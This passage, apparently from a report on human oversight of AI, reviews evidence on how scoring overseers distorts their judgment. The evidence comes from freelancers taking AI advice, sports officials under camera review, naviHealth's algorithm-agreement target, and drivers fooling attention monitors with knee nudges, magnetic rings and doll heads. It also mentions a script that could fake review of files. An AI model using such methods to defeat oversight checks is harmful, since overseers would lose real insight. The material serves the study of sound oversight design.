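Siegel and colleagues left hand-washing studies out of their meta-analysis because hand hygiene is a single, well-defined behaviour, unlike a job with many parts. This difference helps to explain why monitoring did so much for hand washing and so little for performance in general. Using a dispenser is visible and is most of what the hospital wants, even if the machine can't measure how thoroughly someone washed. Opening a payslip is visible too, but the agency wants a correct decision about the claim, which also takes judgment.

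When people are monitored, they may follow a rule more closely but get worse results. In a 2020 study described in Scientific American, truck drivers whose hours were recorded electronically were less likely to exceed the daily limit on driving time but more likely to crash, perhaps because they hurried to finish their routes before their hours ran out. The limit exists to prevent accidents, but a regulator who looked only at the hours would have concluded that the monitoring worked. Siegel and colleagues cite research in which employees concentrated on the monitored parts of their work and disregarded the rest, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts.

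There is much less evidence about how monitoring affects judgment. In Siegel and colleagues' analysis, 15 samples measured the quality of work separately from its quantity, and the correlation with monitoring was again −0.01, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.10. Most of the tasks were too simple to show whether scoring would make overseers more accurate. Researchers usually measured performance by things such as speed and corrected entries, or by ratings of call-centre agents. Typing a figure correctly takes attention, but it doesn't involve deciding whether the figure makes sense.

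Results are more promising where the employer measures something close to the outcome itself. *The Invisible Eye* reports two field studies of monitored employees. In the first, which followed them over time, call quality was better when assessments were closer together. Supervisors may have adjusted how often they assessed people, so more frequent assessment wasn't necessarily the cause. Siegel and colleagues also describe a field experiment in which airline captains cut their fuel consumption, especially when they had a target to meet. Saving fuel takes skill, whereas anyone can keep a document open for longer.

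Tennis umpires may be the closest match to overseers in this research, because their whole job is to make judgments. Almog and colleagues cite earlier work showing that umpires made a different number of mistakes, and different kinds, after professional tennis introduced AI assessment of their calls. The system checked whether each ball had landed in or out, but it did not measure how long the umpire had looked at it.

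## Do people judge differently when their reliance on AI is visible?

The tennis umpires knew that a machine might check their calls, but it gave them no advice beforehand, whereas an overseer of AI usually sees the AI's answer before she decides. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) is the closest known experiment to scored oversight. It tested how people use an AI's advice when someone who can rehire them will see how often they take it.

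### Fifty blurred pictures

In July 2025 Almog hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online labour platform, to sort blurred pictures into 16 categories such as cat, oven and truck. For each of 50 pictures, a worker chose a category and then saw an AI's suggestion. If the two differed, the worker could only keep the first answer or switch to the AI's. Almog told the workers, truthfully, that the AI was right 85% of the time.

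The job paid $10. About 30% of the workers would be offered a second session at $20, and a human resources specialist would score everyone to help decide who got the offer. Almog randomly assigned the workers to three conditions. In the private condition, the specialist would see only how many of a worker's final answers were right. In the public condition, the specialist would also see how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. The third condition was also public, but Almog told these workers he had assured the specialist that every candidate had a good record on Upwork.

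All the workers knew that the specialist had instructions to judge only how accurate each person would be in another session of the same task with the same AI help, so nobody had a reason to hide good use of the AI. The two public conditions gave nearly the same results, so Almog combined them.

| Average result | Reliance private | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all pictures | 30.5% | 26.2% |
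| Switched when the AI's answer differed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Time on first answer | 21.3 seconds | 23.4 seconds |
| First answer right | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Time deciding whether to switch | 10.1 seconds | 9.4 seconds |
| Final answer right | 79.1% | 76.4% |

The statistical evidence is strong for the drops in switching and final accuracy. It is weaker for the two-second (10%) increase in time spent on the first answer, and the other two differences could easily be due to chance. The effects are small. Over 50 pictures, a worker whose reliance was visible switched about two fewer times and got one or two fewer answers right.

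These figures also show that workers overrode the AI, by keeping a different answer, on about 21% of all pictures, up from about 17%, while the AI was wrong on only 15%. An auditor looking for signs of independent review would have seen more overrides and slightly longer dwell times, and might have preferred the group that did worse.

Workers whose reliance was visible used less of the AI's advice, and their additional overrides were about as useful as random ones, much like those of the officer who pads an override quota. Almog tested this by cancelling 14% of the private group's switches at random, which cut that group's accuracy gain from the AI's help from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4. The gain among workers whose reliance was visible was 20.3 points. These workers also spent their extra time on the first answer rather than on deciding whether to accept the AI's suggestion, the part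 of the task that most resembles oversight.

### The penalty workers expected

Almog explains the result with a simple model. Let *p* be a worker's confidence that her first answer is right, and κ the probability that the AI's answer is right. If only accuracy counts, she should switch whenever *p* is below κ. If she expects the evaluator to mark her down for relying on the AI, she switches only when

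*p* ≤ κ − λ

where λ is the size of that penalty, measured in accuracy. Suppose κ is 85% and λ is 10 points. A worker who is 80% sure of her answer then keeps it, although the AI's answer is more likely to be right.

Workers had some reason to expect a penalty for relying on AI, judging by how they treated one another. Almog asked 93 rehired workers from the public conditions to score 20 real profiles of other workers, each showing accuracy and AI reliance. Evaluators were more likely to be partnered with workers they scored higher, and they earned money for every right answer their partner gave in the second session, so they had a financial reason to care only about accuracy. An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about 1 point, but an extra percentage point of reliance lowered it by 0.36. Three more switches to the AI's answer therefore lowered a score slightly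 more than one wrong answer did. For 70 of the 93 evaluators, reliance had a statistically clear effect on the scores they gave, and 69 of those 70 penalised it.

A small penalty might be defensible, because if two workers had the same final accuracy, the one who switched less probably gave better first answers. But both would have the AI's help again in the second session, so this advantage would matter much less than in unaided work.

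In the model, a penalty of 0.36 lowers the cutoff from 85% to 49%. A worker who wanted the best score from these evaluators should therefore have kept any answer that was more likely right than wrong. Turning down good advice can be a sensible response to being watched, but it harms whoever needs the right answer. The penalty may not be limited to freelancers. Almog cites an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which physicians gave lower ratings to the clinical skills of fellow physicians who were described as relying on generative AI.

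Almog thought workers feared the specialist would doubt their ability, and so expected the reassurance about their records to reduce the effect. It made no difference. Switching fell by 4.6 percentage points with the reassurance and 4.0 without it. Workers spent longer on the screen with the message, so they probably read it. In a later questionnaire, workers often said that the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI. A manager who tells reviewers that everyone trusts their competence might get the same response.

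To find out what workers thought their reliance would reveal, Almog let each of them choose whether the public feedback on their Upwork profile would praise their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgment. Only 11.9% of the private group chose confidence, compared with 25.8% of the public groups, who were told that the feedback would also show whether they had used the AI more than average. Almog had also reminded the public groups that heavy reliance might worry future employers, which could have caused part of the difference. But the questionnaire also suggests that workers thought relying on AI would make them seem less confident in their own judgment. The 284 workers who answered it ranked this confidence as the least important of the three qualities to signal in general, but the most important in work with AI.

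That finding matters for overseers because certifiers hope to see independent judgment. If freelancers sorting pictures want to look independent when the stated criterion is accuracy, a benefits officer judged on independence has even more reason to.

### Visible, with nothing to gain

An agency might hope to avoid the problem by attaching no consequences to its log. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) tested nearly that situation with 220 people recruited through the website Prolific. They did the same kind of picture task and could win a $5 bonus if their final answer to one randomly chosen picture was right. Everyone had to join a one- or two-minute video call at the end to learn the result. Half knew that the caller would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare it with the average.

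The caller was Almog, who had no further work to offer them. The people who expected the review still switched 4.5 percentage points less often. Their accuracy fell by 2.7 points, which reduced their chances of winning the bonus. They were also 55% more likely to say the call made them uncomfortable.

Almog suspects that the effect would be stronger in the general population, because people who dislike video calls could decline to take part. The effect was larger among participants from ethnic minorities, but the Upwork experiment found no such difference, so that result needs more evidence.

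Even if an agency promises to use its log only to improve its screens, supervisors may still see how often each officer agrees with the AI. An officer who expects her supervisor to discuss that rate with her may start to agree less, even if nothing happens to her afterwards. A log that shows only office-wide patterns would probably have less of this effect, but neither experiment tested one.

### Is this performed engagement?

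The Upwork result looks a lot like performed engagement. When workers knew that someone would see how much they relied on the AI, their records looked more independent, but their judgment was no better. Almog assigned the conditions at random, so visibility clearly caused the change. But several features of the experiment keep it from proving that overseers would perform engagement if their oversight were scored.

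Nobody in the study faced certification. The specialist could see how often people switched, but no rule rewarded switching less. No one scored dwell time, so the two extra seconds can't have been an attempt to meet a time target. They may well have been real effort by people who expected to use the AI less and looked harder at the pictures, though the pictures were too blurred for this to help.

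Workers who sincerely rely on their own judgment could also leave the same record. A worker who knows that someone will look at her results may feel that her job is to give her own answer, and may trust it more than the AI's. She would then override the AI, as would a worker who believes the AI is right but keeps her own answer for the sake of appearances. The comments about raised expectations suggest that some workers used the AI less because of the specialist, but even they may have thought of this as doing the job properly.

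The loss of accuracy also depended on how good the AI was. No worker's first answers were as accurate as the AI's, so following its advice less often was likely to make their final answers worse. With error-prone software like MiDAS, the same pressure might lead an officer to catch more mistakes, but only if she overrode the right cases, and the Upwork workers showed no sign of becoming more selective about which advice they rejected.

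Most overseers also see the AI's output before they have formed a view, whereas these workers committed to an answer first. An overseer without her own answer may find it harder to disagree with the AI, or may disagree more arbitrarily when she feels she has to.

However, Almog argues that the experiment understates the effect in ordinary workplaces, because he gave the evaluator one clear criterion and a single, fixed task. The effect could also be stronger in certification. The HR specialist in the experiment saw how accurate each worker was, while a certifier with only a log sees overrides and times, so an officer can't rely on good decisions to make up for a high agreement rate.

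### Moving the line without seeing better

Psychologists distinguish a person's criterion, which is how much evidence they need before they give one answer instead of another, from their sensitivity, which is how well they can tell the cases apart. An officer can immediately lower her criterion for overriding by reversing more of the suspensions she has doubts about. To improve her sensitivity, she has to get better at recognising which suspensions are wrong, and she won't learn that from being given a target. The Upwork workers appear to have changed only their criterion.

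Researchers can study this outside an experiment by looking at sports officials, because cameras record where the ball went. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared 109 men's professional tennis matches from before Hawk-Eye review was introduced with 589 from after it. From 2006, players could challenge a call. A large screen then showed the crowd where the camera system had located the ball, and the call was changed if the official was wrong.

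Officials called more doubtful balls "in" under review. Without review, they wrongly called "in" about 25% of balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line. With review, that rate was 8.6 percentage points higher. They wrongly called "out" balls that landed up to 20 mm inside the line 4.1 points less often under review. An earlier version of the study reported fewer mistakes overall under review. In the November 2026 version, the error rate for balls within 100 mm of the line is 1.1 points lower under review, a difference that could be due to chance. The clearest change was therefore in the kind of mistake officials made, though there was no sign that they took less care because the system would correct them.

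Almog and colleagues think the officials were avoiding the mistake that is more awkward to correct. If an official wrongly calls a ball in during a rally, the correction settles who won the point. If the official wrongly calls it out, play has already stopped, and the chair umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, which can start another argument. Challenges corrected 33.8% of wrong "in" calls and only 21.6% of wrong "out" calls. The officials therefore moved towards the mistake that players were more likely to expose, apparently because correcting it caused less trouble.

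This evidence is weaker than an experiment because tournaments did not adopt the system at random. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments that had matches both with and without review, the shift was about a third smaller and no longer statistically clear. But officials also changed their calls within matches. After a public reversal, they shifted later close calls in the direction that would avoid the same mistake. For the first couple of years, nobody used Hawk-Eye's measurements to grade officials, so public correction alone may have been enough to change their calls.

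A benefits officer also faces unequal consequences for different mistakes. If she wrongly suspends a family's payments, the family may appeal, but no one may ever notice a wrong payment. An agency that draws attention to lost appeals might get fewer wrong suspensions and more wrong payments, with the same total number of mistakes.

Baseball gives a more direct comparison of criterion and sensitivity. In 2026 Major League Baseball began to let players challenge an umpire's ruling on whether a pitch had passed through the strike zone, with a camera system making the final decision. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, analysed 4.1 million of these rulings from 2015 to August 2026 to estimate where umpires placed the edge of the zone (criterion) and how sharply they separated pitches on either side (sensitivity). In 2026 the edge moved towards the camera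 system's zone by more than earlier trends predicted, while the sharpness stayed on its existing trend.

With this shift, umpires called strikes on pitches outside the zone 33% to 51% less often than in earlier years, depending on the type of pitch. They didn't improve consistently on pitches inside the zone, and they wrongly called balls on changeups there 36% more often. After an overturned call, umpires tended to move the relevant edge of their zone for the rest of the game, although this was statistically clear only when the correction meant widening the zone. Lee and colleagues could no longer detect the adjustment at the start of the umpire's next game.

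The league also changed the official definition of the strike zone in 2026, so review can't explain all of the change in umpires' calls. Some of that change was probably welcome, since umpires had tended to favour All-Star batters and this difference narrowed. A shift in criterion is an improvement when it brings calls closer to the correct standard. The camera system shows umpires that standard, while an officer whose agency scores her override rate learns only that she should disagree more.

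### Accountable for what?

In the Upwork experiment, people relied too little on advice that was usually better than their own answers. Overseers also sometimes rely too much on automated aids, a mistake the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied in the 1990s. In *Automation*, Skitka reports an experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flying task, half of them with an automated aid that told them when to respond to events. The aid failed to mention six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of those six, while students without it missed 0.2.

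On six other occasions, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted. The students knew that the instruments were always right and that the aid sometimes wasn't, but on average they followed the aid 3.9 times out of six. Excessive trust doesn't fully explain this, because they underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. They seem to have followed the aid because doing so was easier than checking.

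In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) then tested whether making people answer for their conduct would help. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong recommendations. Making students answer for other parts of the task did not have this benefit.

This fits well with Almog's Upwork result. All the workers had to answer for their accuracy, and making a figure for their reliance on AI visible made them less accurate. An agency that wants careful officers therefore has better reason to hold them accountable for correct decisions than for the time they spend or the number of suspensions they reverse.

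Accountability may also have less effect on experienced professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in automated cockpits, and found that making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did better, regardless of what the researchers had told them. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also report in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996) that people who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may make people check, or conscientious people may be more inclined both to feel accountable and to check. In either case, an employer can't assume that scoring people will make them feel accountable.

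### A target for agreement

Almog's workers were more likely to disagree with the AI when their reliance on it was visible, but an employer can push workers to agree. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters for the health news outlet STAT, investigated naviHealth, which manages nursing home care for older Americans with private Medicare Advantage insurance and belongs to the insurer UnitedHealth Group. naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how many days of care patients will need by comparing them with others in a database of 6 million. A case manager collects the patient's records, runs the algorithm, and recommends either more care or an end to payment. A physician makes the final decision.

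Internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained show that the company set case managers a target. In 2022, their patients' combined stays had to come within 3% of the days the algorithm predicted, and in 2023 within 1%. If the algorithm predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, the 2023 target allowed them no more than 101. A case manager could still override the algorithm and support ten extra days for one patient, but the other nine would then have to leave a total of nine days early to meet the target.

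Former case managers told Ross and Herman that they risked discipline or dismissal if they missed the target, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. One of them, occupational therapist Amber Lynch, said naviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including this one. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload. UnitedHealth denies that naviHealth gives employees incentives to use the tool to deny care. It says medical directors make those decisions under Medicare's rules, the target is one of several measures, and supervisors don't apply it to individual patients. Healthcare Dive reports that a lawsuit over the algorithm cites STAT's investigation and that UnitedHealth says the suit has no merit.

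The documents are strong evidence that the target existed. The evidence that it changed people's judgment comes mainly from three former employees, two of them anonymous, and nobody has compared similar patients' cases before and after the target was introduced. Stays also rose above the target in the summer of 2023, so it did not control everything case managers did. But the former employees' account is plausible, because the target gave case managers a personal reason to agree with the algorithm about patients who needed longer stays.

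The same staff left plenty of evidence of engagement. According to a naviHealth training document, case managers had to discuss the algorithm's prediction twice with patients and with their nursing home clinicians, and managers logged and audited each conversation. An auditor could have found a complete record of contact with every patient without learning whether a case manager felt free to recommend another week of care.

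Even an override can be misleading in such a system. In 2021, naviHealth employees complained that one physician kept rejecting their recommendations to continue care. A supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". NaviHealth told STAT that it was unaware of these complaints and trains physicians to read all the documents. A log comparing the physician's decisions with the case managers' recommendations would show a lot of disagreement, while one comparing them with the algorithm's predicted dates might show almost none.

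The override rate also doesn't distinguish overrides that shorten a stay from those that extend it. Sending a patient home five days earlier than the algorithm recommends counts the same as approving five extra days. An insurer that had to show a certifier some disagreement with the algorithm could therefore save money by encouraging reviewers to override it only to shorten stays.

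## What happened in other jobs where attention or checking was recorded?

naviHealth's case managers had to prove that they had talked to patients. Many other people have to leave proof that they were paying attention or had checked something, and in a few settings researchers have compared that proof with what people did. The closest parallel to an overseer of AI is the driver of a partly automated car. The car steers and controls its speed, while the driver watches the road and takes over when the car gets something wrong. Most of these drivers are private owners, not employees, and no certificate depends on their conduct. But the car keeps asking for evidence of attention and penalises drivers who don't provide it, so they can learn what counts as evidence.

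### A hand on the wheel

No car on the market can detect what a driver is thinking, so carmakers usually measure whether the driver's hands are on the wheel or eyes are on the road. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied Tesla's Autopilot when it relied on steering-wheel sensors that measured turning force. These sensors didn't register a hand that rested on the wheel without moving it.

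When the sensor detected nothing for a while, the car began a sequence of reminders:

1. a silent message on the central screen asking for a slight turn of the wheel, with a flashing blue light
2. a red icon and one short tone
3. two short tones
4. a continuous tone, after which the car slowed down and withdrew Autopilot for the rest of the trip

The driver could stop the sequence early without looking at the road, by nudging the wheel, turning a small dial on it or pressing a stalk.

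This signal was wrong in both directions. Drivers ended 126 of 3,858 reminder sequences by moving the wheel with a knee or some other part of the body, which satisfied the sensor while leaving their hands free. Yet in about half of the sequences that stopped at the first stage, the driver had been touching the wheel before the reminder appeared. Of the nine lockouts where the video showed the driver's hands, eight began with a hand on the wheel. Mueller and colleagues counted any touch, so some of these drivers may have had little control of the car. Still, a driver watching the road with a light grip would have learned that paying attention was not enough and that they had to nudge the wheel to satisfy the sensor. A benefits officer might learn the same lesson if she correctly decides a familiar case in three seconds and the software flags her for deciding too quickly.

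Checking that drivers were paying attention also distracted them. They spent about 77% of their time looking towards the road before a first-stage reminder and 56% during it, mainly because they looked at the screen where the message was. The distraction lasted about three seconds, and some of it was unavoidable because a silent message only works if someone looks at it.

### What 14 drivers learned in a month

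Mueller and colleagues gave 14 people a Tesla Model 3 to use as their own car for a month. None had driven a partly automated car before, and all received about an hour and a half of training. Cameras recorded the drivers' faces and hands, the screen and the road. The group drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on.

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
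| Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Average length of a first-stage reminder | 3.45 seconds | 3.08 seconds |
| Hand already on the wheel when the reminder began | 80% | 43% |

First-stage reminders became 26% more frequent and escalated ones 64% less frequent. These drivers would seem to have improved greatly if judged by their escalated reminders, but to have got worse if judged by all reminders.

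Video from ten seconds before a first-stage reminder to ten seconds after it shows that the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth. The share spent on things unrelated to driving, such as handling a phone or eating, rose by 9 points, and so did the share spent looking away from both the road and the screen. Drivers still took about 2.8 seconds to put a hand back on the wheel, but they let go again about a second sooner once the reminder stopped.

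Mueller and colleagues conclude that the drivers had learned the timing of the sequence. The drivers replaced a few long lapses with many short ones, each ending before the car did anything unpleasant. Much of the change came after the first week, so they learned the system quickly.

This is the best evidence here that people learn to satisfy a measure of attention, but another possible explanation is that drivers relax as they come to trust the car, with or without reminders. Studies of another system, Volvo's Pilot Assist, suggest that they do. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the American research organisation behind much of this work, reported in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* that drivers' chances of appearing disengaged had more than doubled by the time they had used the system for a month.

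A later Volvo study followed 29 volunteers for four weeks. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), they ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with Pilot Assist than when driving unaided. Two of the three groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout, even though Volvo had updated the attention reminders before its members drove. The researchers had also recruited this group differently, choosing people who drove a lot on highways, so the result doesn't prove the update failed. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* suggests that frequent driving in conditions where the system works well may have made them relax sooner.

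Growing trust alone doesn't explain the Tesla results, however. If drivers had only become more careless, they should have triggered more reminders of every kind. Instead, mild reminders increased while escalated ones declined, which makes sense if drivers knew how long they had before a reminder escalated. They probably wanted to look away more as their trust grew, and also learned from the reminders how long they could.

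The study can't show how much each contributed, because no comparison group drove the same car without reminders. It also measured behaviour only around the reminders, so it doesn't show whether people became less attentive over whole trips. Darkness and sunglasses left about a third of the first-stage reminders without usable data on where the driver was looking. With only 14 drivers, one person can greatly affect the results, and a single driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

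It is also unclear how many of these drivers were deliberately performing engagement, because the video shows a knee against the wheel but not the reason for it. Someone who nudges the wheel every time a blue light flashes may be tricking the car, or may believe that this is what supervising it involves. IIHS president David Harkey leans towards the second view, saying that people who are trained to treat a nudge as attention will nudge the wheel.

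An officer would probably learn just as fast from a review tool that responded immediately, for example with a warning whenever she decided in under 60 seconds. If her supervisor reviewed the log once a quarter and never mentioned a threshold, she would have far fewer chances to learn what the agency rewarded. Drivers also have a stronger reason than the officer to stay attentive, because a missed hazard could kill them, but the drivers in these studies still looked away.

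### Watching the eyes instead

A camera aimed at the driver's face should be harder to fool than a wheel sensor, which a driver can trigger with a knee. It also measures something closer to the task. Shu (2026) reports in *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars* that the European Union now requires a distraction warning system in all new cars, which makes cameras and other sensors inside the car standard equipment there.

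How much a camera helps depends on the rule for deciding whether a driver is paying attention. In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined two fatal crashes from early 2024. Both involved a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways as long as they keep watching the road. BlueCruise warned drivers who looked away for five seconds, but according to the NTSB, a forward glance of 0.2 seconds reset the timer. By that rule alone, a driver could look at the road about 4% of the time and never receive a warning.

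In the San Antonio crash, a Ford travelling at almost 75 miles per hour hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a highway, killing the Honda's driver. Another car had swerved around the Honda moments earlier, and the NTSB concluded that the Ford driver had adequate opportunity to see the Honda. The Ford's monitoring system saved its data for the last five seconds before the crash. In that time the driver kept looking at the central screen, for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time, and looked ahead three times, for no more than 0.4 seconds in total. The system classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, and gave no warning.

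Nothing suggests that this driver was trying to beat the timer. He told police that he had been following directions to a charging station, and his glances look like those of someone reading a map. He met the requirement by accident. Investigators who had only the system's verdict would have concluded that he was attentive. They could tell that he wasn't because the same device had also stored the direction of each glance. An oversight log that records only "reviewed: yes" omits the equivalent detail.

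The Philadelphia crash, which killed two people, exposed a different weakness. The NTSB found that the driver had probably been using her phone. The camera system couldn't distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object held in the same line of sight, so it would not have warned her if she held the phone there. She was also drunk and driving about 27 miles per hour over the limit, so the monitoring rule was only one of several things that went wrong.

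The NTSB recommended that Ford's system add up short distractions over a longer period instead of starting again after every glance. This resembles the review signatures that Mitchell and colleagues proposed for overseers, which look for patterns across many cases. It would also make the signal harder to fake. A driver judged on the whole of the past minute has to face the road for much of it, and while facing the road has little to gain from not watching it. The driver's mind can still wander, just as radiologists can look straight at a nodule and miss it.

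Carmakers other than Ford also had poor monitoring rules. When IIHS first rated these safeguards, it concluded in *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* that they weren't robust enough. Many vehicles didn't adequately check whether the driver was looking at the road, and many gave reminders that were too late or too weak.

### Devices that pay attention for you

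Some drivers would rather use a device than keep a hand on the wheel. In 2018 a company was selling the Autopilot Buddy, a magnetic ring that clipped onto a Tesla's steering wheel. The ring cost $199 and put a little pressure and turning force on the wheel, so the car behaved as though a hand were there (Autoblog, 2018). The seller called it a "nag reduction device". The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, ordered the company to stop and warned in its *CONSUMER ADVISORY* (2018) that the product's main function was to disable a safety feature.

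Tesla later added camera monitoring, and sellers began offering ways to fool it. InsideEVs' *Tesla Owners Are Using Doll Heads To Fool Full Self-Driving* describes doll heads about the size of a ping-pong ball, which Chinese shopping sites sell to Tesla owners as "travel companions". The owner sticks one near the camera, and the car mistakes the doll's face for that of a driver watching the road. The heads cost as little as $20 to $50, according to Electrek's *Tesla’s self-driving safeguards fooled by $30 doll heads* (2026). So the more sophisticated sensor didn't make cheating more expensive, at least for people willing to buy something.

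These products are the clearest evidence of deliberate faking in the driving case. A knee on the wheel could be a habit, but attaching a doll's head to a car is deliberate. A driver who nudges the wheel has to do it again at every reminder, and each nudge at least brings his attention back to the car for a moment. Once he installs a doll, he is never interrupted again. A reviewer could do the same with a script that opens each file, scrolls through it and waits for a minute before enabling the approve button.

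The number of drivers who use such devices is unknown. Companies sell them, so some people want them, but the buyers could number in the hundreds or the hundreds of thousands. Mueller and colleagues list no such device among the ways their volunteers ended a reminder, but those volunteers were unlikely to buy one because they had borrowed the car for a month and knew that cameras were filming them.

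### The cases that come to light

Dolls and fatal crashes attract attention because something went visibly wrong, so they are a biased sample. In September 2026, US Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi urged the government to act on drivers who sleep in moving Teslas. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that his letter cited 43 videos found by NBC News, 17 from that year. The videos are good evidence that a driver can apparently fall asleep without the car stopping him in time, but we can learn almost nothing from them about how often this happens. Someone has to notice a sleeping driver, film him and post the video, so the true number is surely higher than 43, but it could be a tiny fraction of all trips.

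Crash investigations have a similar bias. The NTSB examined the San Antonio driver's glances because a man had died. That evening, thousands of other drivers may have glanced at a map in the same way and arrived safely, and others may have looked up after a useful warning. The month-long studies are small, but they are better evidence of frequency because they recorded what every participant did, not just the failures.

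Those studies also contain the best evidence that monitoring can help. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to four, two and one in the following weeks. Other research links longer lapses of attention to a higher risk of a crash, so replacing long lapses with short ones may well have made the drivers safer. IIHS cautions that short lapses could become so frequent that the moments of attention between them are worth little, and nobody measured which effect was larger.

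The drivers in the Tesla study may have learned to avoid only the reminders that bothered them, which would explain why severe reminders decreased while mild ones increased. Mueller and colleagues cite a survey in which regular users of these systems found attention reminders only mildly annoying but strongly disliked measures such as a lockout. To get drivers to avoid the mild reminders too, a carmaker would have had to attach a penalty to them or, as Mueller and colleagues suggest, make the system escalate sooner when a driver repeatedly lapses.

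Monitoring doesn't have to provoke resistance. Subaru sells cars with a camera that looks for signs of distraction and drowsiness. IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* (2025) describes a survey in which nearly nine in ten owners who had the feature said they used it most or all of the time, and most believed it made them safer. The survey recorded owners' opinions and didn't measure how they drove. But it makes sense that people would tolerate monitoring they can switch off, since an owner who finds it annoying has no need to fool the camera. If an agency let officers turn off their own review-time alerts, it would lose some data but have less reason to distrust the rest.

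Another approach is to leave people part of the work, so that they have less need to prove they are following it. Some cars let the driver make small steering corrections without switching the automation off. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, owners of these cars were 40% to 48% less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. The comparison rests on what people said they would do, and drivers who like to steer may choose such cars. Similarly, a benefits officer could work out the claimant's income from the payslips herself and compare it with the software's figure. The log would then contain a number she had to calculate, and she would do most of the check by calculating it.

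### How far does the proof take you towards the act?

Driving shows that how much effort a signal takes matters less than what a person has to do to produce it. A driver who faces the road for most of a minute has done nearly everything needed to see a stopped car, while moving the wheel doesn't help him see it. The same comparison applies to other jobs where people must prove they were alert or had checked something. The table lists the shortcut that each kind of record leaves open, but not how often people take it.

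| Setting | What the record establishes | What others take it to show | Easiest shortcut | Usual pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car with a wheel sensor | The wheel moved | The driver is watching the road | A nudge with the knee | Boredom |
| Car with a camera | A face pointed forward | The driver is watching the road | Brief glances, or a doll | Boredom |
| Train with a vigilance button | Someone pressed it in time | The driver is alert to signals | Pressing by reflex | Monotony, tiredness |
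| Surgical checklist | Someone ticked every item | The team confirmed each item together | Ticking them all at once | An operation waiting to start |
| Signed-off audit step | Someone signed for the step | An auditor did the work | Signing without doing it | A fixed budget of hours |
| Sensor beside a prison cell | Someone was at the door at that time | An officer looked in on the prisoner | Touching it and walking on | Many cells, few staff |
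| Keyboard activity log | Keys or a mouse moved | An employee was working | Tapping a key at intervals | Work that involves no typing |

A vigilance button sounds an alarm or stops the train if the driver doesn't press it in time. It works well when a driver has collapsed, because an unconscious person can't press it. It is much less reliable as a test of alertness, because responding to a familiar light or sound takes so little thought that a drowsy driver may manage it, especially after thousands of repetitions. A log of presses is therefore good evidence that the driver was conscious but poor evidence that they were watching the signals. A click on "approve" is similarly poor evidence that an overseer of AI checked what they approved.

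Of these jobs, auditing creates the strongest temptation to sign for a step without finishing it, which accountants call premature sign-off. An auditor who signs without testing a set of invoices might save an afternoon, whereas a tired train driver saves almost no time by pressing without thinking. Signing takes no effort whether or not the auditor did the testing. A supervisor can find unfinished work by repeating some of it, but that uses up the hours the budget was meant to save.

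The sensor beside the cell door makes checks harder to fake than a paper form does. An officer could fill in a whole night's checks on paper from a chair, but the sensor requires a walk to every cell, which is probably the most tiresome part of the round. Looking through the window then takes only a few more seconds, so there is less temptation to skip it. The officer can still touch the sensor and walk on, and catching that would require a video camera in the corridor. As the multitask model implied, opening a payslip resembles this case if finding the file is a large part of the effort. If the file is one click away, opening it is more like pressing the vigilance button.

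The surgical checklist is meant to get the surgeon, the anaesthetist and the nurses to confirm aloud who the patient is and what they are about to do. A nurse can tick each box as the team answers, or tick them all while the surgeon is scrubbing in. The completed form looks the same either way, so only someone in the room can tell whether the conversation took place. Hospitals that want the conversation therefore have reason to train whole teams and watch some operations, as well as collect the forms.

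Keyboard activity is the furthest from what it is meant to measure. Someone can read a difficult contract for an hour without touching a key and be logged as idle, while the workers described earlier who tapped their keyboards over lunch were logged as busy.

Having too much or too little to do can push people towards these shortcuts. Auditors and surgical teams have too much to do in the time available, so producing proof of their work takes time from the work itself. Drivers on an empty highway have little to do, and Mueller and colleagues note that automation makes an already easy drive less stimulating and that people turn to other activities partly to stay alert. Overseers of AI can have either problem. A benefits officer with a long queue is like the auditor, and giving her fewer cases would let her read the payslips. A programmer who approves one harmless command after another is closer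 to the driver. Fewer prompts might help him, but longer prompts or a compulsory wait before each approval would only give him more time in which nothing happens.

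## Do planted errors and blind re-review hold up better?

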